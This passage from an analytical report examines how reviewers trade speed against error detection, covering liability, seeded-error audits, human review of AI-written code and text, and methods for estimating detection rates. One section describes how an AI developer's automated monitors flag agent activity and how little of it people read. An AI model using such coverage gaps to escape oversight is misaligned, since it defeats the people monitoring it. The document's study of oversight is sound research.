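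A negligence rule can work with weaker enforcement. Suppose a court holds the firm in the example liable only if it checks for less than 39 seconds per item. Spending the full 39 seconds costs the firm 39 cents per item and protects it from damages. Checking for less time is cheaper only if the firm expects to pay less than about 37% of the resulting losses. Above that share, the firm has a reason to spend the full time, even though many victims recover nothing. However, the court has to know the right time and establish the time actually spent, and a checker can spend 39 seconds on an item without really searching it.

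Customers can claim on a warranty without suing, but it often covers only part of their loss. If a $20 part fails and causes $500 of damage, a firm that only replaces the part bears 4% of the loss. In the example, that firm would choose a speed at which checkers miss half of the errors.

Reputation can make up some of the difference when buyers learn about mistakes. Large buyers can do this more easily than individual patients. Mello and colleagues describe a group of employers that steers employees towards safer hospitals and insurers that refuse to pay for the consequences of certain avoidable errors, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

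All these remedies work poorly when errors surface late or nobody can trace them. At a discount rate of 7%, a loss ten years away counts for half as much today, and the manager who set the pace may have left by then. Limited assets cause a similar problem. A firm with $1 million that causes $50 million of damage can pay at most 2% of it. The firm in the example wouldn't check anything if it paid only 2% of every loss.

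### Penalties for planted errors

An audit with seeded errors doesn't depend on victims noticing anything. Suppose a regulator or customer plants an error in a share a of items and charges the firm a penalty F for each one it misses. The cheapest checking time becomes

t = τ ln((spL + aF)/(wτ)).

An expected penalty, aF, of $4.50 per item would bring a firm that bears a tenth of the loss back to the full 39 seconds. The auditor could create this penalty by planting one error in every 1,000 items and charging the firm $4,500 for each one it misses. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, as with the fake weapons in airport X-rays.

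The penalty also has to fall on whoever sets the speed. If the firm demands 519 items an hour, checkers have about seven seconds for each and will miss half the errors. Fining them for the misses won't give them more time, and may only make them reject more doubtful items.

Blaming the checker can make the firm less careful. If customers accept that one careless employee caused the problem, the firm keeps its reputation and has less reason to slow the work down. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in the checker's position, who takes the blame for a system's failures without having real control over it.

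## People reviewing code and text written by AI

Software developers increasingly check code written by AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent usually submits its changes as a *pull request*, a proposal that somebody is supposed to review before the changes become part of the program. Agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them, so reviewers either spend less time on each one or fall behind.

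Most of the evidence on how well people review AI-written code and text comes from counts of activity in software projects, which don't include the errors that reviewers missed. Some experiments have also studied reviewers, but they mostly let participants choose their own pace.

### More code for the same reviewers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. By the end of that period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable signs of AI use.

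If these contributors review each other's code and spend the same number of hours on it as before, they now have about a third as much time for each line. If they used to find 80% of the errors, they would now find 43% under the exponential search model. They would miss eight times as many errors as before if the new code were as error-prone as the old.

Reviewers can also leave some code unread. In the same projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

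A recorded review doesn't always involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. About 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review, slightly more than the human-written ones, but a person took part in only 42% of those reviews. So about 30% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review, though someone may have read others without commenting. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer called Copilot, reports in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site involve an agent.

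Changes written by AI agents don't seem to be unusually large. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 of them with 6,135 by people and found that the agents' changes were smaller and were accepted less often (77% compared with 83%). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference in size and that developers merged the agents' work sooner. But in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 47% said that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

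Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with agents over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Pull requests also waited about 3.5 times as long for a review. The code changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

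The study attributes this to habit and a growing workload. The reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and assigned it more of those, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the errors the reviewers let through.

### How many errors the code contains

CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, published a widely quoted comparison in its report *State of AI vs Human Code Generation*. According to LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), the report covers 470 open-source pull requests and gives an average of 10.83 issues per AI-written pull request and 6.45 per human-written one. An issue isn't necessarily a defect. In the Lucent experiment, only 18% of the issues reviewers raised were true defects.

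Independent research also found problems in AI-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of code written by people and by three AI models. The AI-written code contained more high-risk security flaws. The models included early coding systems far less capable than current ones, so the difference is probably not the same size today.

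*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for errors that reviewers had missed at a company that had told its developers to double their output. If reviewers were letting bad AI-written code through, the developers who submitted it should have had to repair it soon afterwards. Developers submitted a fix within a week of an AI-written pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study calls this result suggestive, since it couldn't link a fix to the change that caused the problem and wouldn't count an error that nobody noticed within two weeks.

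### Experiments on code reviewers

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a timed test with seeded errors. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, and the researchers had planted faults in it. They falsely labelled some sections as AI-generated, and showed the same section with the label to some participants and without it to others.

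The label made people look at the code for longer. They spent an extra 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line section, but the label made little difference on very short sections. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements did not change, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that the reading was no more thorough.

Under the search model, more time on a section should mean more faults found, even if the eyes move in the same way. But Khojah and colleagues told participants that they wouldn't assess performance, and did not score detection. They also didn't assign the time, beyond a limit of ten minutes per file. (A reviewer who used all ten minutes would have read about 460 lines an hour, within the usual limits for code inspection.)

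Twelve of the 32 reviewers said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI looked for poor style and structure, and those who didn't trust it checked the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI might therefore spend longer on its code and still miss a logical error.

In other studies, people used an agent and then checked its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) analysed 71 cases in which the agent's code contained a defect with no obvious signs. In 23 of them, people made only generic checks, such as running the example they already had or asking the agent to check its own code. Some found evidence of the defect but still didn't deal with it. They did better in a second round of tasks.

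In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that their instructions hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were other security concerns. The remaining twelve either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still contained flaws. More time would have done little to help participants who weren't looking for security flaws.

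AI help doesn't necessarily make reviewing faster. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which some reviewers saw an AI's suggested fix for each problem they raised. They spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the fix as well. The increase disappeared when the software hid the suggestion until reviewers opened it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert developers who worked with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

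None of these experiments tested whether the same people find more errors in AI-written changes when they have more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and excessive trust as future work.

### Checking text and reasoning

Researchers have measured error detection more often for text than for code. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven answers contained a planted error, always a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length:

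| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% |

People rejected short correct answers slightly more often than short wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. They did best with medium-length answers, but this may have little to do with length. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three in each length group, so one unusually easy question could account for much of the difference. Longer answers also take longer to read, and the experimenters neither controlled nor measured reading time.

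*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested 195 people on school-level mathematics. Each person solved three problems and graded nine worked solutions. The researchers had altered some of these solutions and had an AI write others badly. People solved 81% of the problems and recognised 83% of the sound solutions. They caught 80% of the solutions with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer, and 74.5% of those with flawed reasoning but a right answer.

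A right answer probably makes the steps before it look better than they are. Working out the answer independently also won't expose a flawed step, because the answers will match. People did worst when the solution left out an essential step, with accuracy close to chance. Proofreaders and spreadsheet checkers also have trouble noticing omissions.

The nine AI models in the study had a similar weakness when checking flawed solutions with right answers, and in most of them it was worse. The best model caught 83% of these solutions, and GPT-5, released in 2025, caught only 52%. Every model caught at least 97% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers.

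People took less time to grade solutions than to solve problems, but Sun and colleagues only recorded these times. Two thirds of the solutions contained a flaw, far more than a checker of good AI output would see. At work, checkers would probably miss a larger share of flaws, because people are worse at detecting flaws when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, compared fast and slow judgments. Their 504 participants read news fragments, some written by people and some by older AI models, and judged whether each was real or fake. Judgments that took 34 seconds or less were right 67.3% of the time, and slower ones 74.1%. Participants set their own pace, so the slower judgments may have come from more careful people or involved different texts. Loth and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

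In the same study, detection of fake news fell from 71% in participants' first ten judgments to 61% in their 21st to 30th. But participants averaged fewer than five judgments each, so only an unusually persistent minority can have reached the 21st. These people may have become less accurate as they tired, or they may have been less accurate from the start.

Researchers can assign how much time participants get in this kind of study. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave 393 people either enough time or too little, and varied when they could use an AI model. But it studied how people think with an AI available, not how well they check a finished draft.

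### A better AI, and just as many errors

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows why fewer errors may not get past the person checking AI drafts as the drafts improve. It calculates the checking time that minimizes the total loss, measured in minutes instead of dollars. Suppose a share p of drafts contain one serious error, which takes R minutes to repair if the checker finds it and loses somebody L minutes if it escapes.

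The cheapest checking time, t, is then the one at which

p exp(−t/τ) = τ/(L − R).

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error, and the right side doesn't depend on p. So a checker who knows the AI's error rate and minimises total time will let the same share of drafts go out with an error however good the AI is, until it is so good that checking takes more time than it saves.

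In Lijo's example, τ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error costs ten hours. The best checking times are then:

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors found | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Reducing the share of drafts that contain an error from 30% to 1% saves 17 minutes of checking per draft but does not reduce the number of errors the checker misses. The checker's detection rate falls sharply, dropping below one half once fewer than 1.7% of drafts contain an error. An employer who looked only at the detection rate might blame the checker, even though the checker is correctly weighing the time spent checking against the harm from missed errors.

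The result depends on the assumption that enough checking finds every error. If the checker could recognise only 80% of errors, the rest would escape at any speed, so escapes would fall with the AI's error rate, from 2.85% of drafts at a 10% error rate to 1.45% at 3%. But a better AI may leave errors that are harder to find. If τ doubled to ten minutes, the constant escape rate in the table would double too.

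Lijo also notes that the constant rate follows from the exponential curve, and drifts under detection curves of other shapes.

### Trusting a draft too much

The checker in this model has to know the AI's error rate. If 30% of drafts contain an error but the checker believes only 3% do, the checker spends 6.3 minutes on each draft instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error, ten times as many as when the checker knows the true rate. This saves about 12 minutes of checking time per draft but adds 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors.

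Trusting drafts too little does much less harm than trusting them too much. A checker who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes per draft. Before it stopped checking drafts, a firm with these costs would need to audit about 352 of them and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was low enough.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, people seem to have trusted AI too much. Consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because the AI model GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it were right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes. Lijo points out that they may have known the AI was unreliable but not cared enough about a research exercise to check its answers.

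### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. One Claude model wrote short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies. Another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs and could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours.

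In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a planted wrong figure. The reviewer missed none of them when the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it missed nine, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. With the lower rate, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief on average, and it made none in 29 of the 40. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still contained a wrong figure after review.

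This supports the prediction that over-trust leads to faster and worse checking, although the reviewer was also following its instructions. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. A reviewer told that the error rate was 3% had a good reason to skip the check.

The experiment couldn't test whether the escape rate is constant. The reviewer usually checked either nothing or all nine lines, and checking all nine always caught the error, so no errors escaped when the stated rate was accurate and at least 10%. People searching a long document can miss errors even when they check all of it.

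When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in three Claude models that reviewed proposed fixes to the web framework Django. The models accepted fewer wrong fixes at high effort than at low. For the strongest model, Opus 5.5, medium effort worked as well as high, which looks like the flat part of a speed-accuracy curve.

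### When drafts have to queue

Even a perfect draft takes time to check. In OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt at one. Lijo points out that a firm that reviews every draft at that speed can work at most about 3.7 times as fast as it would without AI, however quickly the AI writes.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model what happens when drafts wait for a limited number of reviewers. They assume that the share of errors missed falls exponentially with review time, down to a minimum that review can't catch. Some missed errors return later as extra work, and time spent on one draft delays the others. In this model, the best response to a longer queue is therefore to let more drafts through unread and check the rest less thoroughly.

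AI can also lengthen the queue while reducing the average work per task. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every 80 minutes on average, and each takes one person 40 minutes by hand. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's waiting-time formula, a task waits an average of 20 minutes to be started. With AI, each task needs 15 minutes of review, but one in ten comes back later and needs another 200 minutes. The average work per task falls to 35 minutes, but the average wait rises to 54 minutes because everything behind a bad draft has to wait for the repair.

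AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing the AI's output and making the expected repairs take less time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team uses AI for enough of its tasks.

### Reading only what a machine flags

When there is too much to review, software can pick out the suspicious items and show people only those. Anthropic does this when it monitors its own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, about one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of them. AI systems first filter and summarise the rest.

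Flagging doubtful points saves reviewers effort. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to verify long AI-written articles with only five checks per article. One version of the software showed a confidence label on every sentence, and the other showed a ranked list of doubtful points with reasons to doubt them. The list cut the average number of checks wasted on sound statements from 1.75 to 0.13, and the time for the whole task from 28.8 minutes to 22.3. People judged 72.5% of the checked points correctly with the list and 62.5% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants said they had hardly read the text that the software left unmarked.

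The main weakness of this approach is that people miss errors the software doesn't flag. If the software flags 80% of errors and people correctly deal with 80% of those, only 64% get fixed, and reading more slowly can't raise that above 80%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) started from these rates in a simulation of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reading flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by also reviewing some cases in the ordinary way. When it flagged every error it could detect, those figures rose only to 21 and 27, because it couldn't detect some kinds of error.

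The software also has to select changes by the right criterion. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that predicts which changes will take the most effort to review, mainly from their size and spread. Reading the 20% with the highest predicted effort would cover more than two thirds of the changes that take the most effort. But a three-line change with a subtle security flaw would probably rank near the bottom.

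### Limiting submissions

The other response is to accept less work. A team at Bloomberg aimed for one pull request a day from its AI agent and received 39 in 55 working days, according to *Pomona* (2026). The team later added a check that automatically rejects any change from the agent longer than 100 lines. This was easy to do because the team controlled the agent.

Institutions that accept work from anyone have less control over how much they receive. In 2025, the computer-science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal review, stopped accepting review and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. According to Naito, it cited a surge in submissions that came largely from AI-assisted writing. In October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. This stops the most prolific submitters from flooding the moderators but doesn't limit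 how many people submit.

Naito argues that institutions need to slow the growth of review work as well as add reviewers. Careful review is possible only while the total time needed to review submissions stays within the reviewers' available hours. If that workload grows by 30% a year, even permanently cutting it by 95% delays overload by only 11.4 years. If the number of reviewers is fixed, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

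A cap on the number of submissions can also encourage longer ones. Naito therefore proposes limiting the total load, estimated from features anyone can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the limit kept the workload manageable for a median of three years longer than adding reviewers alone. In most runs, however, this advantage disappeared if the limit's effect on the workload faded within about six years.

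## Estimating the speed at which a checker misses most errors

Anyone who caps the flow of work to reviewers has to decide how much each of them can check in an hour. One possible limit is the half-detection rate, above which a reviewer misses most of the errors. The table compares the evidence from eleven tasks:

| Task | What varied | Errors known? | Result | Half-detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
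| Sorting oranges | Supply of fruit, set by researchers | Yes | Detection rose with time | 11,200 an hour for serious defects, 2,500 for slight ones |
| Judging displays at a fixed pace | Half a second or one second of viewing | Yes | Correct answers rose from 85% to 90% | None |
| X-ray tests with bags | Screeners chose their own times | Yes | Finds levelled off with time | None |
| Reporting CT scans | Normal or double speed | No | Major misses rose from 6 to 16 in 60 reports | None |
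| Proofreading | Readers chose their own pace | Yes | Readers found 81 to 89% | None |
| Checking a spreadsheet | 45 minutes, or as long as people wanted (32 on average) | Yes | 63% and 52% found | Roughly two an hour |
| Inspecting code at Lockheed Martin | Preparation speed, not assigned | Only those found later | Detection fell with speed | 665 lines per hour of the team's combined preparation |
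| Verifying prescriptions in a mock pharmacy | 36 or 60 orders an hour | Yes | Slightly less accurate at 60 | None |
| Auditing accounts | Season and workload | No | Slightly more misstatements at busy times | None |
| Examining patents | Hours per application, roughly halved by promotion | No | More patents granted | None |
| AI reviewer checking financial briefs | Number of lookups allowed | Yes | 32% caught with one, 48% with three, 100% with nine | Just over three lookups |

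Serious defects in oranges are the only human case here in which researchers set the time, knew the number of errors, and tested both speeds at which people missed less than half the errors and speeds at which they missed more than half. The estimated speeds for slight defects and spreadsheets lie outside the range tested, and the one for code probably does too.

Checking rates range from thousands of oranges an hour to two spreadsheets an hour, so a figure from one job is no use for another. The method of measuring the rate may transfer better.

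### Measuring a new task at two speeds

An employer could plant errors in ordinary work and have a reviewer check it at two speeds. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic idea to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Broadbent described in 1964.

The employer should assign items to the two speeds at random, planting at most one error in each item and none in many of them. Alternating the speeds in short blocks keeps fatigue and practice from affecting one speed more than the other. The reviewer has to use the full time on every item, because stopping early at the slower speed would hide the benefit of extra time. Ideally, the reviewer will find fewer than half of the errors at one speed and more than half at the other, and a short trial run can help the employer choose such speeds.

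The calculation is easiest if the slow speed allows twice as long as the fast one. Let d₁ be the detection rate with t minutes per item and d₂ the rate with 2t minutes. Under the search model with a detection ceiling, d₂/d₁ equals 1 + exp(−t/τ). If r stands for d₂/d₁ − 1, then

τ = −t/ln r and c = d₁/(1 − r).

Suppose a reviewer finds 45% of the planted errors at five minutes per item and 63% at ten. Then r is 0.4, the ceiling c is 0.75, and the mean search time τ is about 5.5 minutes. The half-detection formula gives 6.0 minutes per item, or about 10 items an hour.

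This ceiling applies to the planted errors, and real ones may be harder to recognise. If the reviewer would recognise only 60% of real errors, but finds those as quickly as the planted ones, the half-detection rate is about 6 items an hour. If the reviewer would recognise fewer than half, they would miss most real errors at any speed.

The half-detection rate depends little on the exact shape of the curve, because detection was below one half in one test and above it in the other. If two minutes of the time for each item go on opening files and writing comments, the test results imply a ceiling of 66%, but the half-detection rate changes only slightly, to 10.5 items an hour. If instead the reviewer can recognise every error, spots 18% of them at a glance and takes an average of 12.6 minutes to find each of the others, the curve still passes through 45% and 63%, and the half-detection rate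 is 9.7 items an hour.

The choice of curve matters much more at slower speeds. At 20 minutes per item, the original curve predicts 73% detection, the curve that adds handling time predicts 66%, and the curve that adds errors spotted at a glance predicts 83%. An employer who wants reviewers to catch 80% of errors would have to test slower speeds.

A less time-consuming design tests reviewers only at the slow speed and records when they find each error. Drury and Forsman concluded that letting people search to completion could save considerable time for them and for whoever prepares the samples. The risk is that a reviewer given ten minutes may start more slowly than one given five.

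### How many planted errors it takes

With 50 planted errors at each speed, the 45% has a margin of about 14 points (at 95% confidence), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 59%. Assuming the rate at ten minutes really is 63%, a true rate of 59% would put the half-detection rate at about 21 items an hour. If the true rate were 31%, no exponential search curve could pass through both points, but a straight line between them gives about 7.5 items an hour.

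The 63% catch rate at ten minutes per item has a margin of error of about 13 points, so its lower end is just under 50%. The test therefore can't quite rule out that the reviewer misses most errors even at that speed. The difference between the two speeds is also not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

The ceiling is even less certain, with a margin of nearly 50 points. If the true ceiling were 75%, about a quarter of such tests would produce an impossible estimate of more than 100%. Planting 200 errors at each speed would narrow the range for the half-detection rate to about 8 to 13 items an hour.

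These margins also assume that the planted errors are independent. Errors in the same item aren't, because a reviewer who misunderstands the item may miss all of them. If the employer put the 50 errors into ten items, and errors in the same item had a correlation of 0.2, they would be about as informative as 28 independent errors. The margin on the 45% would grow to more than 18 points. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a comparison of AI code-review methods on planted defects in eight cases, where an apparent result disappeared once the researchers corrected for clustering.

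Very small tests establish almost nothing about speed. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI check found 10 of 12 planted defects, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 55% to 95%. Lijo used 25 defective briefs for each number of lookups. The exponential curve fitted to those results reaches 50% detection at about two lookups, but the AI reviewer caught only 48% with three.

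An employer who only wants to know whether one planned speed is slow enough can test that speed alone, without fitting a curve. If a reviewer finds 63 of 100 planted errors at ten minutes per item, the lower confidence limit on the detection rate is about 54%, so the reviewer is probably catching most errors of that kind.

Engineers who test for cracks have a stricter standard. They plot the chance of detection against flaw size, and often look for the size at which that chance reaches 90% with 95% confidence (Meyer, Lareau and colleagues, 2014, *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*). To show this for flaws of a single size, inspectors would need to test at least 29 flaws, and with only 29 they would have to find them all. Meyer and colleagues also warn against relying on average performance, and suggest basing the curve on the weaker results. The same caution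 applies to a team of reviewers, because a speed at which the average reviewer finds half of the errors is too fast for the slower ones.

### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

Two reviewers who check the same work independently can estimate how many errors it contains without planting any. Biologists developed the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

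Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the errors are all equally easy to find, the share of the other reviewer's finds that the first reviewer also found, m/n₂, should be close to the first reviewer's detection rate, n₁/N, where N is the total number of errors. Therefore

N = n₁n₂/m.

If one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 18 in common, the estimated total is 40. They have found 36 different errors between them, so about four remain.

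The estimate is too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a batch contains 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 24 errors instead of 40, so each reviewer seems to have found 82% of them instead of 50%. Capture-recapture could therefore make reviewers who are working at their half-detection rate look thorough. It also leaves out any errors that neither reviewer could recognise.

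*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors each. Six to eight NASA professionals had checked each document, and the researchers combined their results to simulate teams of different sizes. Most estimates were too low, and no version was accurate enough for teams of fewer than four. With three people, the best version's estimate was typically 27% below the true number of errors. For larger teams, the researchers recommended the jackknife, a version that allows for some errors being harder to find than others.

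Four independent reviewers are more than most employers will pay for. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated teams of two, and favoured a version by Chapman that corrects for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

Using this estimate to decide whether to inspect the work again gave better results than never inspecting it again. The formula still gives an answer when two reviewers find no errors in common, as often happened at Lucent, but the answer then means little. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most studies had evaluated the method and that experience of using it in practice was needed.

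### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors can also help estimate the number of real ones. Briand and colleagues describe how Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972. If a tester finds 30 of 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, the program probably contained about 20 real errors, assuming both kinds are equally easy to find. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted errors are much easier to find.

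*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* is more encouraging about planting errors. Researchers took 17 independently written versions of a program and made 408 copies, each with one planted error. Both planted and original errors could be extremely hard to find, as measured by how long the programs ran before failing. However, errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and planting an error sometimes corrected an existing one. The experiment doesn't show how quickly people would notice these errors by reading the code.

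The best evidence on people comes from airports, which constantly plant fake weapons in X-ray images and sometimes send someone through with a real prohibited item. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners, and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who did better on the fake threats also did better in the covert tests, but screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones. Planted errors may therefore be better for comparing people or speeds than for measuring the true detection rate.

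The fake images are easier more because many of them are simple than because they look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 such images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it. This made it easier to spot, but raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Many fake threats appeared in simple bags or among loose items in a tray, whereas a terrorist would probably choose a complicated bag. When the researchers left out the least complex images, detection was about 10 points lower.

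If the planted errors in the example were also easier to find than real ones, and this raised the measured detection rate by 10 percentage points at each speed, the true detection rates would be 35% and 53%. The half-detection rate would then be about 7 items an hour instead of 10.

For AI output, even choosing which errors to plant is difficult. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that researchers still had no consolidated understanding of the types of bugs in such code or their causes. The choice can strongly affect the result. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the planted errors that copied another company's figure and so left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44 to 67% of each of the other kinds. Lijo had also planned to compare planted errors with the drafting model's own mistakes, but the model made none in 140 briefs.

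A firm could instead collect mistakes its AI has made and put them back into other work. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) does something similar to test AI code reviewers, tracing 584 known defects to the pull requests that introduced them. The best reviewers detected only about a third of the defects. Such a collection is more realistic than invented errors, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Even a small set of real errors could correct a curve based on planted ones. Suppose that at ten minutes per item, the reviewer in the example finds 63% of planted errors but only 50% of real past errors. If real errors take just as long to come upon, the ceiling falls to about 60%, and the half-detection rate is 6 items an hour. Crack inspectors adapt laboratory curves to new kinds of parts in a similar way.

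### Errors that a closer look won't reveal

The search model assumes that an error is in one place and that the reviewer recognises it on reaching it. This suits a wrong figure in a table, but an AI-written report may be wrong because its second page contradicts its ninth, or because it omits an important cost. A reviewer may have to read the whole report before having any chance of noticing such errors. Reading time then acts like the fixed handling time in the steel-bar inspections, and detection can collapse when the reviewer hurries.

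Naito points out that a reviewer of AI text also needs time to decide whether each passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation before checking it, because each needs a different kind of check. Someone reading a thermometer can skip this step because they already know that the number is a temperature.

Some errors can't be recognized without specialist knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Detection rates among AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the reviewer. In all five AI reviews of one bug, the reviewer questioned how the data were sorted but said that a wrong interpolation method was correct. A person who didn't know the convention would probably make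 the same mistake however slowly they checked.

Better tools may speed up checking without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work with an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

The overall half-detection rate can still be about right when errors vary this much, since the curve that included errors spotted at a glance gave nearly the same answer as the simple curve. However, the reviewer may be missing most of the serious errors. Measuring each type separately takes far more planted errors, because 50 errors spread over five types leave ten of each, which gives a margin of error of about 31 percentage points per type.

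### Rare errors, tired reviewers and new models

Planting errors makes them more common, which tends to make reviewers more alert (the reverse of the low-prevalence effect). Suppose the reviewer in the example, doing ordinary work where errors are rare, dismisses one in five of the errors they would have reported in the test. The ceiling drops from 75% to 60%, and the half-detection rate drops from 10 to 6 items an hour. If the reviewer dismisses one in three, the ceiling is 50%, and they can't catch half the errors at any speed. Rarity alone can have effects this large. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes simulated video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

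A test should also include plenty of sound items and count false alarms. *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, on Schneier on Security, quotes an experiment in which people raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

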